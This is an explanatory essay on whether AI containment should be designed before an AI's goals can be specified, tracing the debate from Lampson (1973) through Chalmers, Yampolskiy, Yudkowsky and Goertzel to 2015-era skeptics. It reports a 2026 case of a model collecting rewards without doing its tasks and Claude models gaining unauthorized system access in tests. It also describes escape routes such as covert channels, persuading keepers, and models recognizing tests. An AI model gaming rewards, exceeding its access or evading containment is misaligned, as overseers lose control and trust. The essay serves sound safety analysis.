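# Whether to design containment for highly capable AI before its goals can be specified

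## The question and the terms it needs

AI containment means limiting what an artificial intelligence system can reach and do, so that it cannot affect the outside world without permission, whatever its goals. Researchers have disagreed for decades about when to start designing such limits for AI far more capable than any in existence. Some call the work premature as long as nobody can build such a system or give it a precise goal. Others want to start early because AI capabilities may grow faster than engineers can build secure containment, and because AI most needs containment when nobody can set its goals.

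The AI developer Anthropic faced a small version of this choice in the spring of 2026, which it described that August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it had discarded three days of training on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, after seeing signs that the model was collecting rewards without doing the assigned tasks. By early April the security team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. The model was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and employees were running more autonomous agents (AI systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision) than the old access controls could handle. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Each team could return to its old work only after meeting strict criteria, which most had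 done by early summer. In April the company also froze changes to its training tasks, and reviewers found faults in more than a tenth of them.

The effort left a gap in the testing of models, especially by outside firms. On July 30 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during such tests. One reading is that the company acted months ahead of trouble; another is that it started too late and in the wrong place. By September, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI had both slowed some releases and paused some training, but neither was stopping AI development, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The older and larger dispute over containment is similar, except that it concerns a far more capable machine and the engineers have no existing product to harden.

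### Containment, alignment and the rest

Writers on AI containment use its terms loosely, and the glossary in Barrett and Baum (2016) is still a good place to sort them out. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* diagrams the ways a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, could cause a global disaster. It defines confinement as any restriction built into the AI system itself, such as a metal box that blocks its radio signals. Containment is broader and also includes restrictions from outside the system, such as a second AI that polices the first. Goal safety covers measures that give the AI goals under which it would not cause a catastrophe even if it had the power to.

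Later writers mostly use "confinement" and "containment" interchangeably. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the two words and "boxing" as synonyms. Containment now usually means limits outside an AI's own goals, on its connections, permissions and outputs, that stop it from affecting the world without authorization. A programming agent that works on a machine with no internet connection is contained in this sense. The usual tool is a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which people run or test software. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists sandboxing among its research priorities for agents, as a way to keep their mistakes contained.

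The standard for containment failure has also changed. For Barrett and Baum, containment fails only when an AI gains what they call decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead over humanity to dominate the world. Everything that happened in July 2026 was a containment failure by the current standard, but none of it was by theirs. People who say that containment "has failed already" and people who say that nobody has yet had occasion to try it may be describing the same events.

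Alignment means making an AI's own goals match what its developers or users intend. An aligned assistant with the password to a customer database leaves the records alone, even without a lock, because nobody wanted them deleted. The Singapore glossary says that alignment work currently tends to focus on behavior, which testers can see. Containment leaves the AI's goals unchanged. Anthropic said of its own repairs that containment and monitoring catch dangerous actions without addressing why the model took them.

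Goal specification is the part of alignment that involves stating an objective, or training one in, so that the system pursues what people meant and not something merely close to it. It can fail through specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of an objective in a way its designers did not want. During the February training run, for example, Anthropic had set up a reward to encourage honesty, and the model learned to collect it by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The Singapore AI Safety Institute borrows two questions from systems engineering that apply here: "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" A model that adds disclaimers to collect a reward may pass the first test but fail the second.

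Controllability is how far people can restrict, correct or stop a system at a given level of ability. A company can switch off a chatbot on its own servers, but it may have no way to stop a program that has copied itself onto strangers' machines. OpenAI has tried to keep some of this control with monitoring tools that, as Fortune (2026) reported, alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes much of the literature for never defining "control", and argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Containment is of limited use against that kind of loss.

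The last two terms concern time. A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In 2017, for example, Babcock and colleagues reported that most predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability. It would be fast if an AI went from matching one good researcher to outdoing the whole profession within a month, and slow if the same change took twenty years. Barrett and Baum instead call a takeoff "hard" if it leaves no opportunity for human intervention and "soft" if it leaves some. Those definitions settle in advance whether intervention would be possible, but people disagree about whether a few months would be long enough, so it is safer to use "fast" and "slow" for duration alone.

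Timeline and takeoff are separate estimates, though they may be linked. Barrett and Baum report earlier writers' suggestion that a self-improving AI would take off more slowly if it came sooner, because it would have poorer hardware and programming tools. It would then be easier to contain, but there would be less time to work out safe goals.

In Barrett and Baum's diagram, catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together, including that containment fails and that human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail. Either a container that held or a set of safe goals would therefore be enough to prevent it, so the value of a better container depends on how likely the goals are to be dangerous. Suppose, ignoring the other four conditions, that extra work cuts the chance of a breach from one half to one quarter. If the chance of dangerous goals is 10 percent, the combined risk falls from 5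 percent to 2.5 percent. If it is 80 percent, the risk falls from 40 percent to 20 percent. Barrett and Baum put no numbers in their model, and this calculation is too simple because it multiplies the two chances as if they were independent. An AI with dangerous goals also has the most reason to try to escape. Better containment might also make dangerous goals less likely, since Babcock and colleagues want containers chiefly as places to test and correct an AI's goals.

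### Two ways to fail at a simple objective

It is hard to discuss how likely an AI's goals are to go wrong, partly because the claim "AI cannot reliably pursue simple objectives" is ambiguous. It can mean that the system is incompetent and fails at the task, or that it is competent but pursues something other than what people meant. An incompetent system seems to need little containment, but a competent one pursuing the wrong goal needs more, and the need grows with its ability.

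The standard example of an AI competently pursuing the wrong goal comes from a video game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained by reward to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully but went to the wrong place. The objective had been stated correctly. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent received its reward if and only if it got the coin, but it learned "go to the end of the level" because the two goals coincided during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from goal misspecification, in which the stated objective is a poor stand-in for the intended one.

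*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) offers a test for telling such cases from plain incompetence. The test puts the model in a new situation and checks whether it has the abilities that the intended goal requires. If it has them but its behavior fits some other goal instead, it has learned the wrong goal. If it lacks them, the failure is one of capability. The distinction matters for policy because the two failures need different remedies. If an agent plans with an internal model of how the world works, a better world model should cure its incompetence. But if the agent is planning toward the wrong goal, the same improvement could make matters worse, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), because the agent would pursue that goal more ably. Giving the AI a simple objective does not help much either. Barrett and Baum cite the argument that an AI whose only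 aim is to play chess well could do great harm by hoarding the world's resources to improve its game.

The two failures are harder to separate outside a video game. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal often makes a system bad at its job too, and that developers are unlikely to release a system whose goals are very badly wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, but only about failures that developers can see.

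One attempt to measure the difference comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same task many times over, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats across attempts, and variance is the part that changes between them. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance. Error-incoherence rose as the tested models reasoned or acted for longer. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Bias doesn't prove that a model has a hidden aim, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a science question may simply have learned a false fact.

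Even if they are right, the inference from incompetence to "little to contain" is weaker than it appears. An erratic agent with only a chat window can do little damage, but one with authority to move money or run code on a power company's network can do a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three features of a system's surroundings that affect the danger: how critical the systems it touches are, what channels it can reach the world through, and what actions it has permission to take. A container restricts the last two whether the failure is erratic or purposeful, but it has to be stronger to stop an adversary than to stop accidents.

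### Four positions and three estimates

Most of those who disagree about when to begin hold one of four positions.

1. Wait until real designs exist. A container for an imagined machine will probably fit the wrong machine, and the same engineers could do far more once they have the real one to test against.
2. Start containment early. Secure systems take years of design, outside review and repair, so work that begins when the danger is plain will finish after it has arrived.
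3. Solve the goals first, because no container will hold. A system much more capable than its keepers will sooner or later find a way past them, and from then on its goals are the only protection left.
4. Contain first, because nobody can yet set the goals. The first very capable systems will arrive with aims that their makers cannot vouch for, and people will need a safe place in which to study and correct them.

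These positions are less mutually exclusive than they sound, since someone could consistently want to delay work on containment and start work on goals immediately. Much of the disagreement depends on three estimates.

One term is warning time, the time between when people first see a clear sign of a danger and when protection must work. People who believe in a slow takeoff expect years of warning, during which weaker systems misbehave in ways we can learn from, while those who believe in a fast takeoff may expect weeks. Developers have tried to decide in advance what counts as a clear sign by setting capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which they have promised to have stated protections in place. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

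Lead time is the time needed to design, build, test and adopt a container that people can trust. Most of Anthropic's teams took from April to early summer, but they had a large staff and were strengthening familiar systems. Containing an AI cleverer than its builders is a different task, and Babcock and colleagues thought it worth starting even though such AI might still be decades away. The view that no container will work implies that the lead time is infinite.

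The remaining estimate is fit, the share of early work that will still be useful for the systems that are eventually built. Babcock and colleagues admitted in 2017 that they did not know whether human-level AI would come from a company or a university, or what algorithms it would use, and they tried to design for all the likely cases. Bengio and colleagues call the risk on each side an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

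Let L be the lead time, W the warning time and f the share of early work that fits, and assume a fixed number of engineers whose work after the warning is all usable. If W is at least as long as L, they can safely wait for the sign. If it is shorter, they must start (L − W) / f years before the sign appears. With a lead time of six years and a warning of two, they must start four years before the sign if all the early work fits, eight if half does, and sixteen if only a quarter does. Poor fit is therefore a reason against starting early, because each early year achieves less, but also a reason to start earlier, because more years are needed. If none of the early work fits, no head start helps, and safety depends on a warning at least as long as the lead time.

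## 1973 to 2012: the first proposals to confine a machine with unknown goals

### Lampson's untrusted program

Early work on containment can apply well to later machines, though the oldest example had nothing to do with AI. In the early 1970s many people shared one large computer, and a user might want to run somebody else's program on private data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, asked how that user could stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. He called the user's side the customer and the borrowed program the service. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly, which at least produces wrong answers the customer can complain about, or by leaking the data, which generally leaves no sign.

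Lampson listed the routes a leak could take. The service could save the data in a file that the service's owner reads later, or send a message to another program the owner is running. It could hide information in the bill, which the owner has to receive. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that a second program could read the changes in speed as a code. He sorted the routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information.

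The simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids the service to call any other program. Lampson rejected it as impractical, because even ordinary reading and writing involves the operating system. In his workable version, the service keeps no memory from one job to the next. Any program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well, and the operating system must be trusted. The customer controls whatever goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The bill is a legitimate channel, so the customer calculates it from published prices, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. To hide signals in the covert channels, the operating system may have to slow the service down or add unnecessary disk activity. If that takes too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how much leaks instead. A bill in a fixed format might still carry ten bits, which is enough to identify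 one of 1,024 messages agreed in advance.

Much of this carries over to AI. Lampson wanted to confine any program, so his rules do not depend on what the program is for or what its author intended. He accepted that confinement may stop a program from working. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and modern computers are far more complex than his.

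Other parts of Lampson's approach apply poorly to a very capable AI. Lampson's customer can safely receive any output, because the danger is a leak to a third party. A very capable AI's output might persuade or mislead the person reading it, so that person is also at risk. The rule against memory would also keep an assistant from learning from its work, since it would forget everything after each job. Finally, Lampson measured leaks in bits, but Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that strategic programs can use a tiny leak to send the single most damaging fact, so limiting the amount of information leaked no longer limits the harm, and safety may depend on the programs' goals.

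### Vinge's prisoner and Chalmers's virtual world

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in 1986 that people could confine machines of superhuman intelligence and safely study and use their results. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge disagreed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

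Vinge compared the confined machine to a person locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to keepers outside who think a million times more slowly. If the keepers spend one minute reading a message, the prisoner has nearly two years to prepare the next one. Vinge wrote that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to escape. He thought a mind that was better in kind as well as speed would be harder to hold than this prisoner, who is only a fast human.

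Vinge's analogy is persuasive that the machine would have time to plan an escape, but less persuasive that it would get out. The keepers still decide how many messages to accept and which advice to follow, and a prisoner with two years to polish a sentence still needs somebody to act on it. But people would have built the machine in order to act on its advice, and if they ignored all of it to stay safe, they would gain nothing from the machine. Vinge was also offering an intuition about a particular kind of prisoner, whereas some writers in 2021 would offer formal proofs.

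Drexler's other option, as Vinge describes it, was to build rules into the machine's mind, which requires someone to specify what the machine may want or do. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favor the dangerous version. The same reasoning applies to any container that makes a product slower or less useful, whether or not the machine could escape. Vinge thought competition made superhuman machines inevitable if they were possible at all, and he proposed more work on using computers to extend human intelligence, rather than a rush to design better goals or containers.

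The philosopher David Chalmers was more hopeful at first. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report on one of his talks, he thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to AI far beyond the human level. He argued that it would also be the safest route if people ran it inside a virtual world, because they could control the effects.

By 2010, Chalmers had changed his mind about how much control confinement would give. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes internal constraints, which shape an AI's abilities and values, from external ones, which limit its relations with us. The ideal external constraint is a simulated world from which nothing can leak out. People could watch the AI there under many conditions and give it access to the real world only after deciding that it was benign. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof version is "impossible,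 or at least pointless", because a useful AI must affect us somehow and merely observing it lets information out.

The people watching the AI are a further weakness, because they can let it out. An AI that could talk to them might describe the diseases it would cure if they released it. One far beyond human ability could work out from human psychology exactly what to tell them. Chalmers argued that it would not even need to talk to them if it had access to human texts, since it could learn our psychology from those and behave in whatever way would lead its observers to release it. So the designers must also stop information from leaking in, by not communicating with the AI and by removing any hints that somebody designed its world. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly do so even then.

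Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems, at around the human level or somewhat above it. He expected at least an initial period in which people could observe these systems without giving them control, and he thought this almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. If the systems turned out badly, their makers could leave them isolated or slow the simulation down while working on others. He was reluctant to see the simulation switched off, since that would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious. If the systems turned out well, the makers could allow limited communication first, then later grant them physical access and access to their own code.

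Simulating such a world's physics in detail takes enormous computing power, and the AI can run only as fast as the underlying computer allows. A simpler world with the AI's mind running outside it would need less computing power, but the AI would then find it harder to inspect and improve itself. Chalmers saw this as partly an advantage, because it would slow any runaway growth.

Designers can put an AI in this container without knowing its goals, since the point of watching it is to find them out. This matters most if the AI is evolved or trained, the route Chalmers had favored, because its designers then control only the starting point and the process. Designers who program an AI directly might be able to write its goals in. Chalmers warned that systems evolved to maximize their own reproduction were not especially likely to defer to another species. But the decision to release the AI still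 depends on judging its goals from its behavior, and an AI that knows it is being watched may behave well only for that reason. Keeping it unaware of its observers would therefore help them judge its goals as well as contain it.

Developers have since done the opposite by training language models on vast amounts of human text, and the models can often recognize a test. Chalmers's general warning about texts still holds, but his specific design assumed a way of building AI that the industry did not adopt.

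### An AI that only answers questions

If an AI has to affect the world to be useful, one option is to limit it to the narrowest useful effect. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined what they called an Oracle AI, which only answers questions. It has no robot body or internet connection, and people read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. It can't run a factory or carry out an experiment itself, but its advice could still be very valuable.

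People can restrict an Oracle's actions without knowing its goals, but they need to know at least some of its goals to trust its answers. An Oracle asked how to reduce traffic deaths might recommend a policy that cuts them by ruining the economy, or one that happens to give the Oracle more influence. The people who carried out its plan would then be taking actions that the Oracle couldn't take itself. "Thinking Inside the Box" therefore examines ways of shaping the Oracle's motives alongside physical barriers and procedures, such as resetting it between questions so that it cannot pursue a long plan. Such a reset is close to Lampson's rule against memory.

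They found the exercise discouraging. Physical barriers were always worth having but were not enough, and the other methods each had serious problems. An Oracle would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. They did not take this as a reason to give up or wait, arguing that people had studied the subject so little that modest effort could bring a lot of progress. That is a reasonable case for some early work, though it weakens as the easy discoveries run out.

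Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, continued Chalmers's work on the problem. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) defined an AI version of the confinement problem, reviewed existing solutions and proposed a protocol for making confinement more secure. It borrowed much from computer security, including the concern with covert channels. Yampolskiy's later essay, *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

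His strictest level of security allows only a few multiple-choice questions, as Babcock summarizes it in slides on containment. Five questions with four possible answers each give 1,024 combinations, or ten bits, the same amount that could escape through Lampson's bill. Ten bits are hardly enough for a persuasive speech or a hidden program. They are also not enough for a new proof or the design of a medicine, so people would have to produce the candidates themselves and ask the AI to choose among them. Even a one-bit answer can do great harm if the question is important, for example if the AI is asked whether a new drug is safe and answers wrongly, by mistake or on purpose.

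Yampolskiy also wanted to encrypt important parts of the AI's program so that the AI could compute with them but not analyze them. Babcock lists this encryption and the few-bits rule under "expensive strategies". In the slides, Babcock also imagines a team without a working general AI saying it will use containment software as long as the software doesn't get in the way. This is Vinge's worry about competition on a smaller scale.

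None of these restrictions requires knowing the AI's goals. Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol might let people benefit from superintelligence while delaying its harm. In the later essay, he considers long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. A container with that purpose only has to hold until somebody has finished the work on goals, but if nobody is doing that work, the delay achieves very little. It also does nothing about a rival who builds a similar system without containing it.

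### Yudkowsky: the goals have to come first

By 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the safety of advanced AI, had objected to confinement itself. He argued that a mind much cleverer than its keepers would find a way past them, most likely by persuading one of them to release it, which better hardware would not prevent. To support this, he played the AI in five role-play experiments and tried to talk a human guard into letting him out. He sometimes succeeded, but the guards were people who had approached him and, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject, the text of the sessions is not public.

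So the designers, in his view, have to get the AI's goals right before they build it. The most demanding version is what Chalmers describes as provably friendly AI, a system whose makers can prove that it will always have certain benign values and that any system it creates will have them too. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect the first human-level AI to come about this way, but he considered the approach an ideal worth aiming for.

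Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against a plan to keep a superintelligence locked up indefinitely while making full use of it, and none of the writers above defended such a plan for long. It is weaker against a container meant only to buy time, or one for early systems that are little or no more capable than their keepers. The goals-first plan offers no fallback if the work on goals is late or contains a mistake. Even if that work seems to have succeeded, a container is still needed because, as Chalmers observes, people who have designed an AI to be benign will want to check that it is before giving it free access to the world.

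### Goertzel: build early systems first

Ben Goertzel thought that researchers could not learn enough about an AI's goals without building the AI. He was developing OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities like a human's. The Singularity Institute had helped fund the project in 2008 and for a time gave him the title of director of research. When he later wrote about his work, commenters told him that building an AGI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everyone. He replied in an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

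Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the institute's view that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He said he had found no clear argument for it, so he put one together from four claims. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. The second is that human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them would soon drift into something with little respect for people. The third is that once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff, meaning a fast and self-driven one, is fairly likely. The fourth is that a hard takeoff without a provably friendly design will probably end badly for humans.

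Goertzel found the first claim fairly plausible and doubted the rest. He argued that human values have changed a great deal over time and look robust. He was even more doubtful about the proof, because any proof about a physical machine assumes that current physics is right, and because nobody knows how to turn an everyday notion like "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computation to build.

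Goertzel proposed four steps. First, researchers would build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video-game characters and robot butlers. Second, they would study how those systems think and how they behave ethically. Third, they would use the results to develop a theory of AGI intelligence and ethics. Fourth, humanity would choose what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing, or creating an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world. He thought any theory written before the first two steps would be mostly guesswork. He also thought delay would harm people, since many die every day of diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. He counted the economist Robin Hanson, who later made his own case for waiting, among the informed people who rejected the Scary Idea.

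This is a better argument against an early theory of machine goals than against early containment. Lampson's rules required no theory of how the confined program works, and researchers were still building on them fifty years later. Chalmers's virtual world relied on a wrong guess about how AI would arise. Early work on containment seems to keep its value when it assumes little about the machine, though two examples are weak evidence. Goertzel's second step also requires a safe place to study the early systems, which is what Chalmers wanted to provide. They would have disagreed about how to run it, because Goertzel thought an AI would learn human values best by interacting with people in real life, while Chalmers wanted to keep information about people away from the AI.

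The plan depends on AI gaining dangerous abilities gradually. Goertzel admitted that a hard takeoff was possible and that he could not confidently estimate the odds. He thought one very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. If he was wrong, an early system could become dangerous during the first or second step, before anyone had a theory or a container and before humanity had made its choice.

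Goertzel's plan can run into trouble even if he was right, because a gradual approach to human-level ability does not guarantee a slow takeoff afterward. Suppose it takes ten years to go from an artificial toddler to a system as bright as a very bright human, and one more month to reach something far beyond us. The obvious sign Goertzel was counting on would then come only a month before protection had to work. If a trustworthy container takes six years to build, engineers would have to start about four years after the toddler. They would have real systems to learn from by then, as he wanted, but they could not wait for the sign.

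The fourth step has a problem at any rate of progress, because one of its options is to pause, yet Goertzel insists in the same essay that humanity will not voluntarily halt technological progress. His opponents agreed. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, listed this among the points on which the two seemed to agree, along with the likelihood of AGI within the century and the need for careful effort to make it go well. If they were right, Goertzel's plan would end with fewer options than he described, and people would probably go ahead with whatever protection they had already built.

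## 2014 to 2017: leading researchers call the worry premature, and others reply

The argument reached a much wider public in 2014, when Nick Bostrom, one of the three researchers who had examined the Oracle, published *Superintelligence*. In his best-known warning about badly specified goals, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into them. The entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears, and several leading AI researchers answered that it was far too early to worry.

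The researchers mostly argued about whether to work on the danger at all, and mentioned containment only occasionally. But if all work on the danger is premature, so is work on containment.

### Brooks, Ng and LeCun

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that deep learning, the method behind the recent advances, could teach a machine to recognize a cat in a picture but gave it no intentions or wants. He thought the Roomba perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world, yet it treats a person like any other obstacle and has no concept of a house. With spectacular luck, he thought, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. Malevolent AI would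 probably take centuries, because it would need a direct understanding of the world, tools that could outmaneuver people, and enough insight into humans to outwit them.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted comparison in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People may colonize Mars one day, he said, and in hundreds of years it may be crowded and polluted, but working on that now is not productive. In a shorter written version, which HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he complained that fears of killer AI were already leading policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom" when job losses were the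 more pressing problem.

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, gave a much shorter timescale. In a Facebook post that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes at length in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, he called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and said that any risk of one "wouldn't be for another few decades". He argued that building a robot that took over the world would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. In a speech the following year, which OODA Loop quoted, he said nobody had to worry about a secretive company solving general AI within five years.

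"Too early" covers three claims here: that the danger is far away, that no design exists yet to work on, and that ordinary engineering will fix faults as they appear. Any of them could be true without the others. Useful work might be possible today even if the danger is a century away, or impossible even if it is only ten years away.

### The danger is far away

The skeptics' opponents largely agreed with them about how far off highly capable AI was. LeCun had presented his estimate of "decades" as a point of disagreement, but Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Singularity Institute, replied that it was probably right and that he and Bostrom had been saying so all along.

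The record supports Muehlhauser. The institute had by then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) cites a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. Muehlhauser and Bostrom both expected it later than the respondents did. They wanted to start safety work at once because they thought it would need several decades of preparation.

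Brooks's claim of "centuries" was bolder, and he defended it oddly. He cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's review of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than non-experts and that predictions clustered 15 to 25 years after the date they were made. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. Sotala replied that, in that case, nobody should be confident that human-level AI was far away either. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) compares this with flight. Someone in 1850 had good reason to doubt that a heavier-than-air machine would fly within 60 years, but no reason to be certain that it was centuries away.

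Brooks had better evidence than the failed forecasts. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) pointed out that a program could correctly label a photograph of a baby but give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts. People who saw the correct label wrongly assumed that the program understood the image. This is a good reason to distrust impressive demonstrations, but it doesn't show when highly capable AI will arrive. In the same essay, Brooks recalled that many researchers had been wrongly sure that backpropagation, the learning algorithm from which deep learning grew, had no future.

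Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thought it was a mistake to argue about how far off highly capable AI was. In his 2019 reply, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he argued that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution.

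To be safe, researchers must start early enough to finish before the danger arrives. Suppose safe AI takes 30 years of work. If the danger arrives in 2050, the survey's median date, they could start as late as 2020. To be ready for the survey's 10 percent chance of arrival by 2024, they should have started in 1994. A distant median is therefore not very reassuring when the estimates are so widely spread.

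But the 30 years was a guess, and so was MIRI's "several decades". A skeptic who thinks the work would be quick can accept Russell's reasoning and still decline to start. If the work took five years, researchers preparing for 2024 could have waited until 2019. MIRI's best evidence that it would be slow came from computer security. The computer scientist Kathleen Fisher had observed that researchers take little interest in securing a capability until someone has shown it is possible, and that companies treat security as a cost. MIRI inferred that safe AI would arrive later than AI unless its designers had a big head start. That is plausible, but Fisher's observations don't show how many years later.

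Ng's complaint about resources concerned the cost of early safety research. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) compared such research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. In 2014, by MIRI's count, only a handful of people worked on the safety of advanced AI, so the cost was very small. The comparison justifies a small field more easily than a large one. It also assumes that early work will be of some use when the danger comes.

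### No design exists to work on

Ng doubted this, saying in the Splinter interview that evil AI was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". Not knowing how to work on the problem is a harder objection than its distance, and the asteroid analogy doesn't address it. Engineers would know what they had to deflect because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but in 2015 nobody knew how a very capable AI would work.

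Russell also turned Ng's comparison against him, arguing that AI research was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. He was right that companies were already spending heavily to build very capable machines, whereas nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars. But engineers know what people breathe and can design an air supply before they have a spaceship. Ng thought researchers lacked the equivalent knowledge about AI.

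A better answer was to name work that people could do. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell described a method he was already studying, inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a score and learns whatever behavior raises it. In the inverse version, the program observes a person's behavior and infers what score that person seems to be trying to raise. For example, a household robot that sees its owner stumble out of bed, grind some beans and then look happy should infer that people value coffee in the morning. Ng had worked on this approach himself, publishing a paper with Russell on algorithms for it in 2000.

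Other researchers also thought they had something to work on. In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for grants funded by Musk. Many groups were willing to do the research, but that doesn't show that their results would suit the machines that were eventually built.

*Research Priorities*, which gives examples of the research the letter called for, also discusses containment. Russell and his co-authors thought "containers" might be useful for systems that could do harm in a less controlled setting, if nobody managed to specify the systems' objectives properly or keep control of them. They suspected that designing a container for every kind of AI might be prohibitively difficult. In that case, engineers might do better to design an AI and its container in parallel,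 using the AI's strengths and weaknesses to guide the container's design.

Much of Ng's objection still applies to that suggestion, since nobody can finish such a container before the AI has a design. But researchers could still work on the general parts. One of these, seL4, already existed. It is the core of an operating system, and its developers had checked it mathematically against a formal specification. A container could run on software like that whatever kind of AI was inside.

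Such proofs have the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". Russell and colleagues explain that a system with such a proof can still behave badly, either because the assumptions are false in the real world or because the requirements are wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can satisfy that requirement perfectly by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

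A containment requirement such as "no data leaves this machine except through this one channel" is much easier to write down than a goal such as "be beneficial". But a container is vulnerable in its assumptions, because a proof offers no protection against a channel its authors left out. Lampson had doubted that anyone could find every channel.

MIRI cited post-quantum cryptography as a precedent. This field designs codes to resist quantum computers larger than anyone can yet build, and it is a good example of useful work on a defense before the attacker exists. But cryptographers already knew from mathematics which problems a large quantum computer could solve, while AI researchers had no such theory of what a very capable AI could do. Ng's claim was still too strong, because researchers in 2015 could work on parts of a container, though not on a complete one fitted to a particular AI.

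### Ordinary engineering will fix the faults

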